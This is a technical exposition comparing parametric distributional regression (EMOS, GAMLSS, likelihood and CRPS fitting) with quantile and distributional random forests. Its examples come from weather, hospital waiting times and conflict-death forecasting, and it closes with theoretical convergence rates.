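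The link is the formula that gives each parameter from the covariates. In the example, it is linear for the mean and logarithmic for the standard deviation. The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive and makes effects multiplicative, so doubling $s$ always multiplies $\sigma$ by $\sqrt2$. The forecaster chooses covariates separately for each parameter, and here $m$ determines only the mean and $s$ only the standard deviation.

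For a time series, the forecaster also has to decide how the past influences the future. Jordan and colleagues forecast the quarterly growth of the US economy with

$$
Y_t=c_0+c_1Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,
$$

where the error $\varepsilon_t$ is normal and its variance switches between two levels, because growth fluctuated much more in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Such a formula gives forecasts for every horizon. If the error had a constant standard deviation of 2 and $c_1$ were 0.5, the forecast's standard deviation would be 2 for the next quarter and 2.3 for a year ahead.

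The coefficients can also change over time. Because the errors of weather models vary with the season, Gneiting and colleagues refitted EMOS for each forecast, using the 40 most recent days with data. *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) instead used several years of data and added a sine and a cosine of the day of the year to the formula for the mean.

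### Maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS

To fit the coefficients, the computer looks for the values that give the best average score on the training data. Maximum likelihood uses the log score, which for a normal forecast means minimising

$$
\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\log\sigma_i+\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Bigr].
$$

Minimum-CRPS fitting instead chooses the parameters that minimize the average CRPS, calculated with the closed-form formula. This usually requires an iterative search from starting values. Gneiting and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best solution and that its result can depend on the starting values.

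Unusual outcomes affect a maximum likelihood fit more than a minimum CRPS fit. A small increase in $\mu$ changes the log score at the rate $-z/\sigma$, which is unbounded, and the CRPS at the rate $-(2\Phi(z)-1)$, which stays between −1 and 1. An outcome five standard deviations from the centre therefore pulls on the mean five times as hard as an outcome one standard deviation away under maximum likelihood, but only about one and a half times as hard under minimum CRPS. The contrast is greater for the standard deviation, because the pull under maximum likelihood grows with the square of $z$, so a few very bad forecasts can make all the fitted distributions wider.

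If the model is correctly specified, both methods approach the true coefficients as the training set grows. *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data* (2025) extends such results to covariates that are fixed in advance instead of drawn at random. Under the usual regularity conditions, maximum likelihood has the smallest variance of any consistent method in large samples.

How much efficiency minimum CRPS loses relative to maximum likelihood depends on the model. For a large sample from a single normal distribution, the two score formulas imply that the variance of the estimated mean is $\pi/3\approx1.05$ times as large as under maximum likelihood, and that of the estimated standard deviation is $16/\sqrt3-8\approx1.24$ times as large. Minimum CRPS therefore needs about 5% more data to estimate the mean equally well and 24% more for the standard deviation. In a simulation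 by Jordan and colleagues with 1,000 normal samples of 500 values each, the two methods gave very similar estimates, though the estimated standard deviations varied slightly less under maximum likelihood. *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) reports a much larger loss in one multivariate model of extremes, where minimum CRPS was only about half as efficient.

### What it means when the two fits disagree

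The ranking can reverse on real data. Gneiting and colleagues fitted the same EMOS model for temperature in the Pacific Northwest by maximum likelihood and by minimum CRPS. Intervals that should have contained two thirds of the outcomes contained 72.7% after maximum likelihood and 68.6% after minimum CRPS, and the maximum likelihood intervals were 9% wider on average. Minimum CRPS also had a slightly better CRPS (1.606 against 1.615) and even a slightly better log score. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that maximum likelihood tends to produce forecasts that are too wide, and many meteorologists have used minimum CRPS since.

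Gebetsberger and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that the normal family was wrong. At an Alpine weather station, they found the same excess width with a normal distribution. The minimum-CRPS forecasts were sharper, but too many outcomes fell in their extreme tails. With a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, calibration improved greatly and the minimum-CRPS and maximum-likelihood fits almost coincided. Across 11 stations and many forecast horizons, the t version had a lower CRPS than the normal one in 80% of the regressions fitted by minimum CRPS and 86% of those fitted by maximum likelihood.

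They then simulated 5,000 outcomes from a logistic distribution, which also has heavier tails than the normal, and repeated this 1,000 times. With a logistic model, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less. With a normal model, the methods gave different spreads, and the maximum likelihood spread was larger. Fitting a model both ways is therefore a simple way to test its assumptions. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence about those assumptions than disagreement, because both fits can share the same mistake. In *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012), for example, the two sets of estimates for peak wind speeds differed by less than two standard errors, which is compatible with a suitable distribution family but doesn't establish that the family is suitable.

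The fitting method also matters when a parametric model is compared with a forest. Gebetsberger and colleagues found that each fit generally did better on the score it minimised. A misspecified model fitted by maximum likelihood is therefore at a small, avoidable disadvantage if the comparison uses the CRPS. However, fitting by minimum CRPS gives days that are hard to predict more influence on the coefficients, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, the CRPS gives more weight to cases with widely dispersed outcomes.

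### GAMLSS: smooth curves for every parameter

EMOS in its basic form assumes straight lines. Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2005), in *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape*, replaced them with a much larger class of formulas, known as GAMLSS. Each parameter $\theta_k$ of the chosen family has its own equation,

$$
g_k(\theta_k)=\beta_{k0}+\sum_j f_{kj}(x_j),
$$

where $g_k$ is a link such as the logarithm and each $f_{kj}$ is a smooth function of one covariate. There may be equations for skewness and tail weight as well as for the centre and the spread. The EMOS example is the special case of a normal family with $f(m)=0.9m$ in one equation and $f(s)=0.5\log s$ in the other.

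The smooth functions are usually splines. Each one is a weighted sum of simple fixed curves (*Scalable Estimation for Structured Additive Distributional Regression*, 2023), so fitting it again only requires estimating coefficients. A penalty on wiggly functions keeps them from fitting noise. If a weather model is too warm in winter and too cold in summer, a spline in the day of the year can fit that pattern, whereas a sine and a cosine would fix its shape in advance.

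GAMLSS still leaves much to the forecaster. *Regularized Regression by Composition* (2026) points out that the analyst has to specify the distribution family. GAMLSS also adds the functions of the covariates together, so on the link scale each covariate has the same effect whatever the values of the others, unless the forecaster includes a joint function of two covariates. In *Distributional Regression Forests for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasting in Complex Terrain*, Schlosser, Hothorn and colleagues (2018) had 80 covariates for rainfall in the Alps, which gives 3,160 possible pairs. Their expert-specified GAMLSS used only eight terms for the location and five for the scale, including one joint effect in each. Rigby and Stasinopoulos assume that outcomes are independent given the covariates and any random effects, so the forecaster has to use these to capture any dependence over time.

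### Correct specification and how it fails

Let $F_{\theta,x}$ be the forecast CDF for coefficients $\theta$ and covariates $x$. The model is correctly specified if there is a single $\theta^*$ such that

$$
F_{\theta^*,x}(y)=\mathbb P(Y\le y\mid X=x)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y .
$$

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, which is demanding. The EMOS example satisfies it only if temperatures on days with $m=10$ and $s=2$ really are normally distributed, and if the same four coefficients give the exact distribution for every combination of $m$ and $s$. Wessel and colleagues consider models in practice to be generally misspecified. When a model is misspecified, more data reduce the estimation error but not the error from the wrong formula.

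Choosing the wrong family of distributions can make common events look rare. Suppose a region averages four violent incidents a month, with a variance of 20. A Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, gives a 1.8% probability of a month without incidents, while a negative binomial distribution with the correct mean and variance gives 20%.

The link is inaccurate if the true relationship has a different shape. For example, electricity demand might be 50 gigawatts plus one for every degree that the temperature is above or below 15 °C. If 5, 15 and 25 °C are equally common, the best straight line is flat at 56.7 gigawatts, which is 6.7 too high on 15 °C days and 3.3 too low on colder and hotter days.

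Leaving out a covariate can have a similar effect. Suppose half of all days are sunny and half are cloudy. Temperatures are normally distributed with a mean of 25 °C on sunny days and 15 °C on cloudy days, and a standard deviation of 2 °C on both. A normal model that includes cloud cover is correct. If the model omits cloud cover, it has to fit a single normal to a distribution with two peaks. The best-fitting normal peaks at 20 °C, where its density is about eight times the true density.

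In a time series, the model may get the average size of the errors right but be wrong about how that size changes over time. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in calm quarters and 2 in turbulent ones, and both kinds of quarter are equally frequent, a model with constant variance would use a standard deviation of about 1.46. Its 90% intervals would contain practically every outcome in calm quarters but only 77% in turbulent ones.

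Correct specification is always relative to a set of covariates. In the cloud example, a forecaster without data on cloud cover could use a mixture of two normal distributions. That model would be correctly specified given what the forecaster knows, but it would forecast worse than the model with cloud cover. A correctly specified model can also forecast worse than a misspecified one that has better covariates. In the simulation with four imaginary forecasters, for example, the climatological forecaster did worse than Hamill's forecaster.

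### What subject knowledge adds to a covariate

A domain-informed covariate often condenses many raw inputs into one number. The ensemble mean $m$, for example, summarises dozens of runs of a physical model, each based on a vast number of observations. A clinic could likewise multiply the number of people in the queue by the average consultation time and divide by the number of doctors on duty. The regression then has to estimate only one coefficient, rather than how three covariates combine. Condensing can also discard information. Gneiting and colleagues had five runs, which came from different analyses of the weather and were not equally good. Replacing them with their mean made the scores up to 7% worse.

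Other covariates straighten a curved relationship. In the electricity example, the temperature's distance from 15 °C turns a V-shaped relationship into a straight line, so the simple model becomes correct. Schlosser and colleagues raised both observed and predicted rainfall to the power 1/1.6 to reduce its skewness. They also included a joint effect of predicted afternoon rain and the energy available for rising air in the model for the centre of their GAMLSS, because the two together indicate possible thunderstorms.

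Subject knowledge can also supply a covariate for the spread. The standard deviation of the ensemble is useful because the runs diverge more when the atmosphere is harder to predict, but how much it helps varies by period. For a forecast on 25 May 2000, Gneiting and colleagues estimated its coefficient as practically zero, because the ensemble variance had a correlation of only 0.11 with the squared forecast error over the preceding training days, compared with 0.33 over the whole half-year.

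A forest can use all of these covariates too, but some help it more than others. Its splits depend only on the order of a covariate's values, so taking a root or a logarithm of a covariate changes almost nothing. The clinic's combined covariate could help much more, because a tree needs many cuts to approximate a product or a ratio. A covariate for the spread may help less than it should, because the standard splitting rule compares only means.

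A fair comparison has to state which model received which covariates. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) gave their basic EMOS model only the mean and standard deviation of the temperature forecasts, while their QRF could also use forecasts of cloud cover, soil moisture and many other variables. A difference in their scores therefore mixes the effect of the method with that of the extra information. Rasp and Lerch also fitted an EMOS model with the additional covariates, which is a closer match for the forest, but it differs from the basic version in also using maximum likelihood instead of minimum CRPS and a logarithmic link for the standard deviation. Isolating the value of the covariates would require running both the forest and the parametric model with each set and leaving everything else unchanged.

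## Where freedom from a fixed shape pays

A parametric model depends on the forecaster's knowledge of what produces the outcome. Where that knowledge is missing or wrong, a QRF can still use patterns that nobody wrote into a formula.

### What a forest finds unprompted

Suppose half the patients at a clinic see a nurse soon after arriving and the other half need a blood test first, but nothing recorded at the desk shows who needs the test. Ten similar patients waited 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 minutes. If a forest weights these patients equally, it forecasts a wait of either about ten minutes or about an hour. A normal distribution fitted to the same waits has a mean of 35 minutes and a standard deviation of 25, so its peak is far from every observed wait. It gives a 45% chance of a wait between 20 and 50 minutes and an 8% chance of a negative wait. Whether the next patient waits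 10 or 60 minutes, the CRPS is 12.7 minutes for the forest and 15.1 for the normal forecast.

A quantile regression forest also handles skew without special treatment. If most of the outcomes in the leaves are short waits and a few are very long, the forecast has a long right tail. That tail can't extend past the largest outcome in the training data, which is a serious limit when forecasting electricity price spikes. The spread can also differ between patients, because each forecast uses its own set of past cases.

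A tree can also represent a sudden change at some value of a covariate with a single split, while a straight line spreads the change over the covariate's whole range. Trees can represent interactions without product terms. For example, after separating children from adults, a tree can split only the adults by hour of arrival.

The search for the best split also tends to pass over useless covariates, but they can still crowd out useful ones when each split considers only a random subset. If only one of 40 covariates matters and each split considers 13 at random, the useful one is unavailable at about two thirds of splits and has a 14% chance of being unavailable at five in a row. With six candidates per split, that chance rises to 44%.

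### Waiting times in an emergency department

Hospital waiting times have many of these features. Arora, Taylor and Mak (2020), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department*, used records from a large British public hospital. After they removed incomplete and implausible entries, the data covered 334,635 patients with minor or major injuries that were not urgent. They trained their models on data from 2014–2017 and tested them on data from 2018.

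They forecast the time from registration to treatment, which averaged 87 minutes, and the time from the nurse's initial assessment to treatment, which averaged 73 minutes. The covariates described the time of arrival, the patient's age and sex, the number of staff, recent waits and the number of patients at each stage of their visit. The forecast at assessment also used the patient's condition. The forest had 500 trees, considered a third of the covariates at each split and did not split groups of fewer than five patients.

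| Method | CRPS at registration (minutes) | CRPS at assessment (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| QRF | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Linear quantile regression | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| Waits in the most recent hours, number of hours tuned | 28.0 | 26.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 31.3 | 29.2 |
| Waits in the last four hours | 31.7 | 29.8 |
| Waits at the same hour on previous days | 34.4 | 34.2 |

The QRF scored more than 20% better than the four-hour window, which many American hospitals use for the waits they publish. Its lead over linear quantile regression was only 3% at registration and 8% at assessment. Arora and colleagues attribute the larger lead at assessment to nonlinear effects of the new information about the patient's condition. That is plausible, because the QRF's score improved by 2.4 minutes between the two forecasts and the linear model's by only 1.2.

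Freedom from a fixed shape was evidently not enough without a good measure of similarity. Like the forest, the nearest-neighbour method reuses past waits without assuming a shape, but it did worse than a simple average over recent hours. It measured similarity separately for each category of covariates and weighted the categories equally, so age and sex together counted as much as all the information about crowding. A forest learns these weights from the outcomes, which helps to explain its advantage.

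Age was the forest's most important covariate, probably because the hospital treats patients aged 16 and under in a separate children's department. These patients waited an average of 77 minutes from registration, compared with 90 for the others. A forecaster who knew about the department could have added an indicator for children to the linear model. Waits were longest between about 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., a pattern that a linear term for the hour of the day cannot fit.

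Part of the forest's small lead at registration may come from how Arora and colleagues turned the linear quantile estimates into full distributions. They estimated 11 quantiles between 5% and 95%, joined them with straight lines and used the shortest and longest training waits as end points. Because they had removed only waits of 14 hours or more, the longest could be close to 840 minutes. If a patient's 95% quantile is 200 minutes and the true tail beyond it is exponential with a mean of 50 minutes, spreading the last 5% of probability evenly up to 840 minutes would add almost 0.4 minutes to the expected CRPS, about half of the forest's 0.7-minute lead.

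The study also did not test a model with a fixed distributional family, such as a gamma distribution whose parameters depend on the queue. One method used queueing theory, through covariates that divide the number of patients by the number of staff, but it produced only point forecasts and so had no CRPS. The results are good evidence that a QRF forecasts better than the rolling averages hospitals use, but weaker evidence that it forecasts better than a carefully built parametric model.

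### What a split on the mean can miss

The ordinary splitting rule works well for waiting times partly because waits that are longer on average are usually more spread out, so a split that separates the means also separates the spreads. It fails when only the spread changes. Suppose three patients at one desk waited 28, 30 and 32 minutes, and three at another waited 10, 30 and 50. Both means are 30, and the squared deviations add up to 808 whether or not the patients are separated by desk, so the rule has no basis for separating them. With more patients, the rule would sometimes make this split, but only because of random differences between the means.

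Three kinds of forest change the splitting rule. The generalised random forests of Athey and colleagues compute the quantiles of each group before splitting it, label each outcome by the quantiles it lies between, and choose a cut that separates the labels. Here, the labels for very short and very long waits would all belong to the second desk. When Athey and colleagues simulated a covariate that changed only the spread, their forest detected the change and Meinshausen's did not.

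Distributional random forests, which Domagoj Ćevid and colleagues introduced in 2022, compare the whole distributions on the two sides of a cut. They use the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more similar outcomes are to others on their own side than to those on the opposite side. The method also works when the outcome has several components, such as wind speed and temperature together. (A further group of forests fits a parametric family and splits where its parameters change.)

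Duchemin and Obozinski (2026), in *Efficient Distributional Regression Trees Learning Algorithms for Calibrated Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasts*, choose the split that most reduces the CRPS itself. If every case in a group of $n$ receives the group's own distribution as its forecast, the average CRPS is

$$
H=\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|y_i-y_j| .
$$

This is 5.89 minutes for the six patients together. It is 0.89 minutes at the first desk and 8.89 at the second, an average of 4.89, so splitting the patients by desk appears to gain a minute.

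With only three patients at each desk, that gain is unreliable, because each wait is included in the distribution used to forecast it. Duchemin and Obozinski show that leaving each case out of its own forecast multiplies $H$ by exactly $n^2/(n-1)^2$. The corrected values are 8.48 before the split and 11.0 after it, so the tree should not split. If 100 patients had each of the six waits, the corrected values would be 5.91 and 4.92, and the split would be worthwhile.

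The correction therefore also determines when the tree stops growing. In a simulation with 600 training cases and very deep trees that could split groups as small as five, intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 73% without the correction and 87% with it. When groups needed at least 20 cases to split, the correction made little difference.

Calculating $H$ directly for every possible cut would be far too slow for large datasets. Duchemin and Obozinski instead update it as each case moves across the cut, which reduces the time for one covariate to about $n\log n$ steps.

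### How much the other splitting rules gain

Duchemin and Obozinski tested their forests on six public datasets. They drew 1,000 training cases and 3,000 test cases 300 times, and approximated the CRPS from 19 quantiles. One forest split on the CRPS and another on the sum of the pinball losses at those 19 levels. The simplest method they compared with the forests was a separate linear model for each level.

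| Dataset | QRF | CRPS splits | Pinball splits | Linear quantile models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.93 | 1.88 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| GPU | 104.35 | 94.83 | 97.15 | 182.47 |
| Turbine | 1.31 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| Cycle | 4.11 | 3.87 | 3.88 | 4.51 |
| Red wine | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| White wine | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

CRPS splits did 3% to 15% better than the QRF on four datasets and 8% to 11% worse on the two wine datasets. Pinball splits did as well as the QRF or better on all six. The wine results should be treated with caution because one of the wine datasets has only 1,599 cases, too few for the 3,000 test cases described. The gains on the other datasets may not come entirely from the splitting rule, because the new forests averaged the quantiles of their trees, whereas a QRF averages the distributions. However, Duchemin and Obozinski found in preliminary tests that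 this choice mattered little.

They describe the QRF as implicitly assuming a normal distribution, because minimising squared error is the same as maximising a normal likelihood. This is true only of how the trees choose their splits. The distribution of outcomes in a leaf can still have any shape, as in the clinic example. An unsuitable splitting rule therefore makes the forest use its data less efficiently, but it does not make the forecast normal.

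The linear models won on only one dataset, Turbine, but there their CRPS was about half that of the best forest. On GPU, their CRPS was almost twice that of the best forest. The advantage of a flexible learner thus depended heavily on whether a linear relationship fit the data. Like the forests, the linear models assumed no family of distributions, so these tests give better evidence about the form of the relationship between predictors and outcome than about the shape of the forecast distribution.

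### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

Conflict deaths have almost every feature that makes it risky to assume a fixed family of distributions. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) forecasts monthly deaths in 13,110 grid cells covering Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 km wide near the equator. In an average month of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of cells had any deaths. The positive counts were very skewed, with a median of five and occasional values in the thousands.

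They split the task into two stages. A classifier estimates the probability that any deaths occur in a cell, and a second model, trained only on cell-months with deaths, forecasts how many. If the classifier gives a probability of 3%, 30 of the forecast's 1,000 values come from the second model and the other 970 are zero. Without the first stage, nearly every leaf of a forest would consist of zeros.

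For each forecast horizon from 3 to 14 months, an automatic procedure chose the best method using data from before the test years. In the first stage, random forests or boosted trees did two to three times as well as logistic regression on a score for ranking rare events. In the second stage, the candidates were a QRF, a distributional random forest and NGBoost, which builds trees one after another to improve the parameters of a chosen distribution family, here the log-normal.

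NGBoost had the best CRPS in 75% of the models for the whole region, and the two forests that assume no distribution family did best only occasionally. Learning the effects of the covariates from data was therefore clearly useful, but when there were deaths to count, a fixed shape usually did better than a free one. One likely reason is that the second stage had fewer than about 17,500 positive cases to learn from, and extreme counts were rare even among those.

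The table compares the CRPS of the combined model with that of three simple benchmarks. One always forecasts zero. The other two use counts from a recent 12-month period as the forecast distribution, one from the cell alone and the other from the cell and its neighbours.

| Year | Tree-based model | Always zero | Past year, same cell | Past year, cell and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
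| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 |

### Why tiny differences can be large

The model's average lead over the best benchmark of each year was only 0.007 deaths per cell and month. But almost all of a year's 157,320 cell-months are peaceful, and every sensible method forecasts those nearly perfectly. If the whole improvement came from the 0.5% with deaths, it would average about 1.4 deaths in each, which is considerable when their median is five.

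The proportional improvement is also hard to interpret. An always-zero forecast has a CRPS equal to the average number of deaths, so a single very deadly war raises the score of every method. The model's CRPS was lower than that forecast's by 0.014 in 2019 and 0.010 in 2022, but its skill score fell from 12.5% to 0.9% because far more people died in 2022.

Mittermaier and colleagues used a simulation to judge the size of such differences. They started with nearly perfect forecasts and replaced a growing share of those for violent cell-months with zeros. The CRPS rose by about 0.01 for each additional 10% replaced, so a lead of 0.007 corresponds to recognising roughly 7% more of the violent cell-months. They conclude that the lead is not random variation, but the simulation only shows how large an improvement such a lead could represent. The model's lead in all six years is better evidence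 that it was not luck.

Averaged over all countries, the model ranked fifth of six methods on the CRPS, because it always assigns a small probability to violence and so scores worse than an always-zero forecast wherever none occurs. Among countries that had deaths in a given year, it had the best average rank.

### How parametric count models fared

Mittermaier and colleagues built their model for the VIEWS challenge, a public competition in forecasting conflict deaths that attracted 24 entries from 13 teams. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*. The teams made forecasts for 2018–2023 and then, before the events, for the 12 months from July 2024. They could forecast for grid cells, whole countries or both, and the main score was the CRPS.

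Several entries used parametric count models, which *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same article, describes in more detail. Patrick Brandt fitted regressions with Poisson, negative binomial and Tweedie distributions (the last allows exact zeros as well as a long tail). Tobias Bodentien and Lotta Rüter fitted a negative binomial distribution to each country's recent counts and used CRPS to choose how far back those counts went.

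A count distribution with the wrong dynamics can forecast very badly, as one of the organisers' benchmarks shows. The benchmark repeats the last known count for a whole year, with Poisson variation around it. Its country-level forecasts for 2023 started from the counts of October 2022 and had a CRPS of 679, against 54 for always forecasting zero. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 1,000 has a standard deviation of only 32, so it gives almost no probability to the sharp fall in the count when a war ends.

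PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported interim standings for the live forecasts in February 2025. A benchmark based on past conflict led for both countries and grid cells. Its country version treats the counts of the past 12 months as equally likely. Brandt's negative binomial model and an entry by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius were close behind for countries.

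*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) presents Randahl and Vegelius's model, which moves each country between conflict states defined from subject knowledge and draws the number of deaths according to the state. In the grid-cell forecasts, the tree-based models of Mittermaier and colleagues ranked just behind the benchmark. Another team used a QRF for its grid forecasts, with topics from newspaper articles among the covariates, but PRIO did not name it among the leaders.

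These standings do not favour fixed shapes over free ones. The leading benchmark has no fixed family. It works like a forest with a single leaf, except that people chose what the leaf contains, which is the last year of observations from the same place. Most forecasters already know that recent violence in a country is the best guide to violence next month. The close results of the negative binomial and Markov models show that a suitable count model can compete when it includes the same persistence. But the standings covered only part of the forecast year, and one unexpected war could change them.

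### Do pretrained models change the small-data argument?

QRFs and boosted trees are trained from scratch on each new dataset, whereas pretrained tabular models reuse what they learned from earlier ones. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets to forecast the outcomes of some rows from other rows with known outcomes. For a real problem, it takes the whole training set as input and returns a probability for each of many small intervals of the outcome, without further fitting. Its forecasts can be skewed or have several peaks, like those of a QRF, but unlike a QRF's they come with a density, so the log score applies directly.

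With perfect training, such a network would give the Bayesian forecast for the kind of data it was trained on. This forecast would average over every mechanism that could have produced the artificial datasets, weighting each by its prior frequency and by how well it explains the observed rows. No other method using the same information could have a better average log score on datasets of that kind. With 100 cases, this could be a large advantage over a forest, which needs many nearby outcomes to approximate even a straight line.

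Pretraining therefore weakens one common argument for parametric models, that forecasters with little data need them because flexible learners are too noisy. It does not weaken the case for a correct parametric model. Someone who knows that a count follows a negative binomial distribution with a known link has already ruled out nearly all the mechanisms that pretraining leaves open. The network also cannot account for a hospital's separate children's department unless a covariate encodes this. If the true mechanism is rare among the artificial datasets, pretraining may even bias the network's forecasts when data are scarce.

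Rankings of tabular models by squared error do not test the spread or tails of their forecasts, so they cannot show which model gives the best probabilistic forecasts. A fair test would give TabPFN, a QRF and a GAMLSS model the same few hundred cases and the same covariates, chosen with domain knowledge, and compare their CRPS on later data.

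## Why a correct parametric model needs less data

A consistent forest and a correctly specified parametric model would give the same forecasts with unlimited data, because both approach the true distribution. With a few hundred or a few thousand cases, the speed at which each approaches it matters. Theoretical results describe this speed fairly precisely for parametric models and for simple methods that average nearby cases, but less completely for forests.

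### Error from the form and error from estimation

Let $R(F)$ be the expected score of a forecast $F$ on new cases and $F^*$ the true distribution. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted coefficients of a parametric model and $\theta^*$ the coefficients with the best expected score. Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, split the excess score of the fitted model into two parts:

$$
R(F_{\hat\theta})-R(F^*)=\underbrace{R(F_{\hat\theta})-R(F_{\theta^*})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(F_{\theta^*})-R(F^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} .
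$$

A parametric model has estimation error because its coefficients are estimated from a limited sample. If the model has the wrong form, it also has approximation error, which remains even with the best possible coefficients. A correct model has no approximation error.

A forest also has both kinds of error, but more data reduce both because its leaves can become narrower while still gaining cases. In a parametric model, more data reduce only the estimation error, so the case for using one depends on how quickly that error falls.

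### Five parameters and 250 cases

For a correct model with $p$ parameters fitted by maximum likelihood, the expected excess log score is close to $p/(2n)$. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, outline the reason. The expected log score has its minimum at the true coefficients, so near them it rises with the square of the error:

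$$
R(F_{\hat\theta})-R(F^*)\approx\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top I\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*).
$$

The Fisher information matrix $I$ measures how steeply the score worsens as the coefficients move away from the truth. In large samples, the errors $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ are approximately normal with covariance $I^{-1}/n$. The coefficients are therefore estimated most accurately where errors would worsen the score most, and the two effects cancel. As a result, $2n$ times the excess behaves like the sum of $p$ squared standard normal variables. Each has a mean of 1, so the expected excess is $p/(2n)$.

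With five parameters and 250 training cases, the expected loss in log score from estimating the parameters is 0.01, so the fitted model typically gives the outcome a density about 1% lower than the true density. This result doesn't depend on the distribution family or on how noisy the outcomes are.

The formula is accurate only for large samples. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the exact expected excess with 100 cases is 0.0105, close to the formula's 0.01. With 10 cases it is 0.175, well above the formula's 0.1. Another estimation method would not help much, since maximum likelihood is already optimal in large samples. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) gives the same leading term, $p/(2n)$, for Bayesian forecasts, which average over plausible coefficients instead of choosing one set. Their expected excess can differ from that of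 maximum likelihood only in smaller terms of order $1/n^2$.

### The same rate for the CRPS

The excess CRPS also falls like $1/n$ if the forecast CDF changes smoothly with the coefficients. A small error in a coefficient then shifts the CDF by a proportional amount, and the CRPS squares that shift. The expected squared error of a coefficient is of order $1/n$, so the excess CRPS is too.

For a normal distribution without covariates, fitted by maximum likelihood, the calculation gives

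$$
\text{expected excess CRPS}\approx\frac{5}{8n}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi},
$$

where $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ is the expected CRPS of the true distribution. If $\sigma$ is 2 °C and there are 100 past temperatures, estimation adds 0.007 °C to an unavoidable score of 1.13 °C.

A forecaster who assumes no shape could use the 100 past temperatures as the forecast distribution. At each threshold, the variance of the empirical CDF is $G(z)(1-G(z))/n$, so the expected excess is exactly $1/n$ times the unavoidable score, or 0.011 °C. Giving up the normal shape therefore makes the excess 1.6 times as large, but it still falls like $1/n$. Not knowing the shape of a distribution thus adds little to the CRPS. Methods differ much more when the distribution depends on covariates in an unknown way.

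### A more general guarantee

The $1/n$ results assume a smooth model and a large sample. Dombry and Zaoui prove a bound that holds for finite samples, and for wrong models as well as correct ones. They consider $p$ coefficients that minimize the CRPS on the training data and show that the expected estimation error is at most

$$
2\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(2n^p)}{n}},\qquad c=64(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2),
$$

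once $n$ is large enough. The constant $\beta_1$ limits how heavy the tails of the outcomes are, and $\beta_2$ does the same for the average absolute size of the values forecast. The coefficients must also lie in a bounded region, and small changes in them must change the forecast only slightly. EMOS and the neural networks of Rasp and Lerch meet these conditions if the covariates are bounded and the outcomes have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

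This bound falls roughly like $\sqrt{p\log n/n}$, much more slowly than $1/n$. With five coefficients, going from 1,000 to 10,000 cases reduces it 2.7-fold instead of tenfold. The rate is slower because the proof bounds the gap between the training score and the expected score over all possible coefficients at once, and that gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The proof does not use the fact that the score is nearly flat around the best coefficients.

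The bound is also far too large to be a useful estimate of the error. For outcomes with a standard normal distribution, five coefficients and 1,000 cases, it is at least 3.0, while the expected CRPS of the true distribution is 0.56. The bound is useful because it guarantees that the fitted model approaches the best one in its family, even if that family does not include the true distribution.

Dombry and Zaoui's guarantee weakens further when the tails are heavier. If the outcomes and forecasts have only $q$ bounded moments, the bound falls like $n^{-q/(2(q+p))}$. With four moments and five coefficients, ten times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of only 1.7. The bound is an upper limit, so actual models may converge faster.

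### What smoothness alone can achieve

Suppose now that the forecaster has no formula and knows only that similar cases have similar distributions. Pic and colleagues make this precise with a smoothness parameter $h$ between 0 and 1. The $d$ covariates lie in a unit cube, the spread of the outcomes is bounded, and for any two cases $x$ and $x'$ the true CDFs satisfy

$$
\Bigl(\int\bigl(F^*_x(z)-F^*_{x'}(z)\bigr)^2dz\Bigr)^{1/2}\le C\,\|x-x'\|^h .
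$$

With $h=1$, the distribution changes at most in proportion to the distance between the cases. Pic and colleagues prove that the best worst-case rate for the excess CRPS is

$$
n^{-2h/(2h+d)} .
$$

For any method, some distributions that meet the conditions are so hard to learn that its excess cannot fall faster than this.

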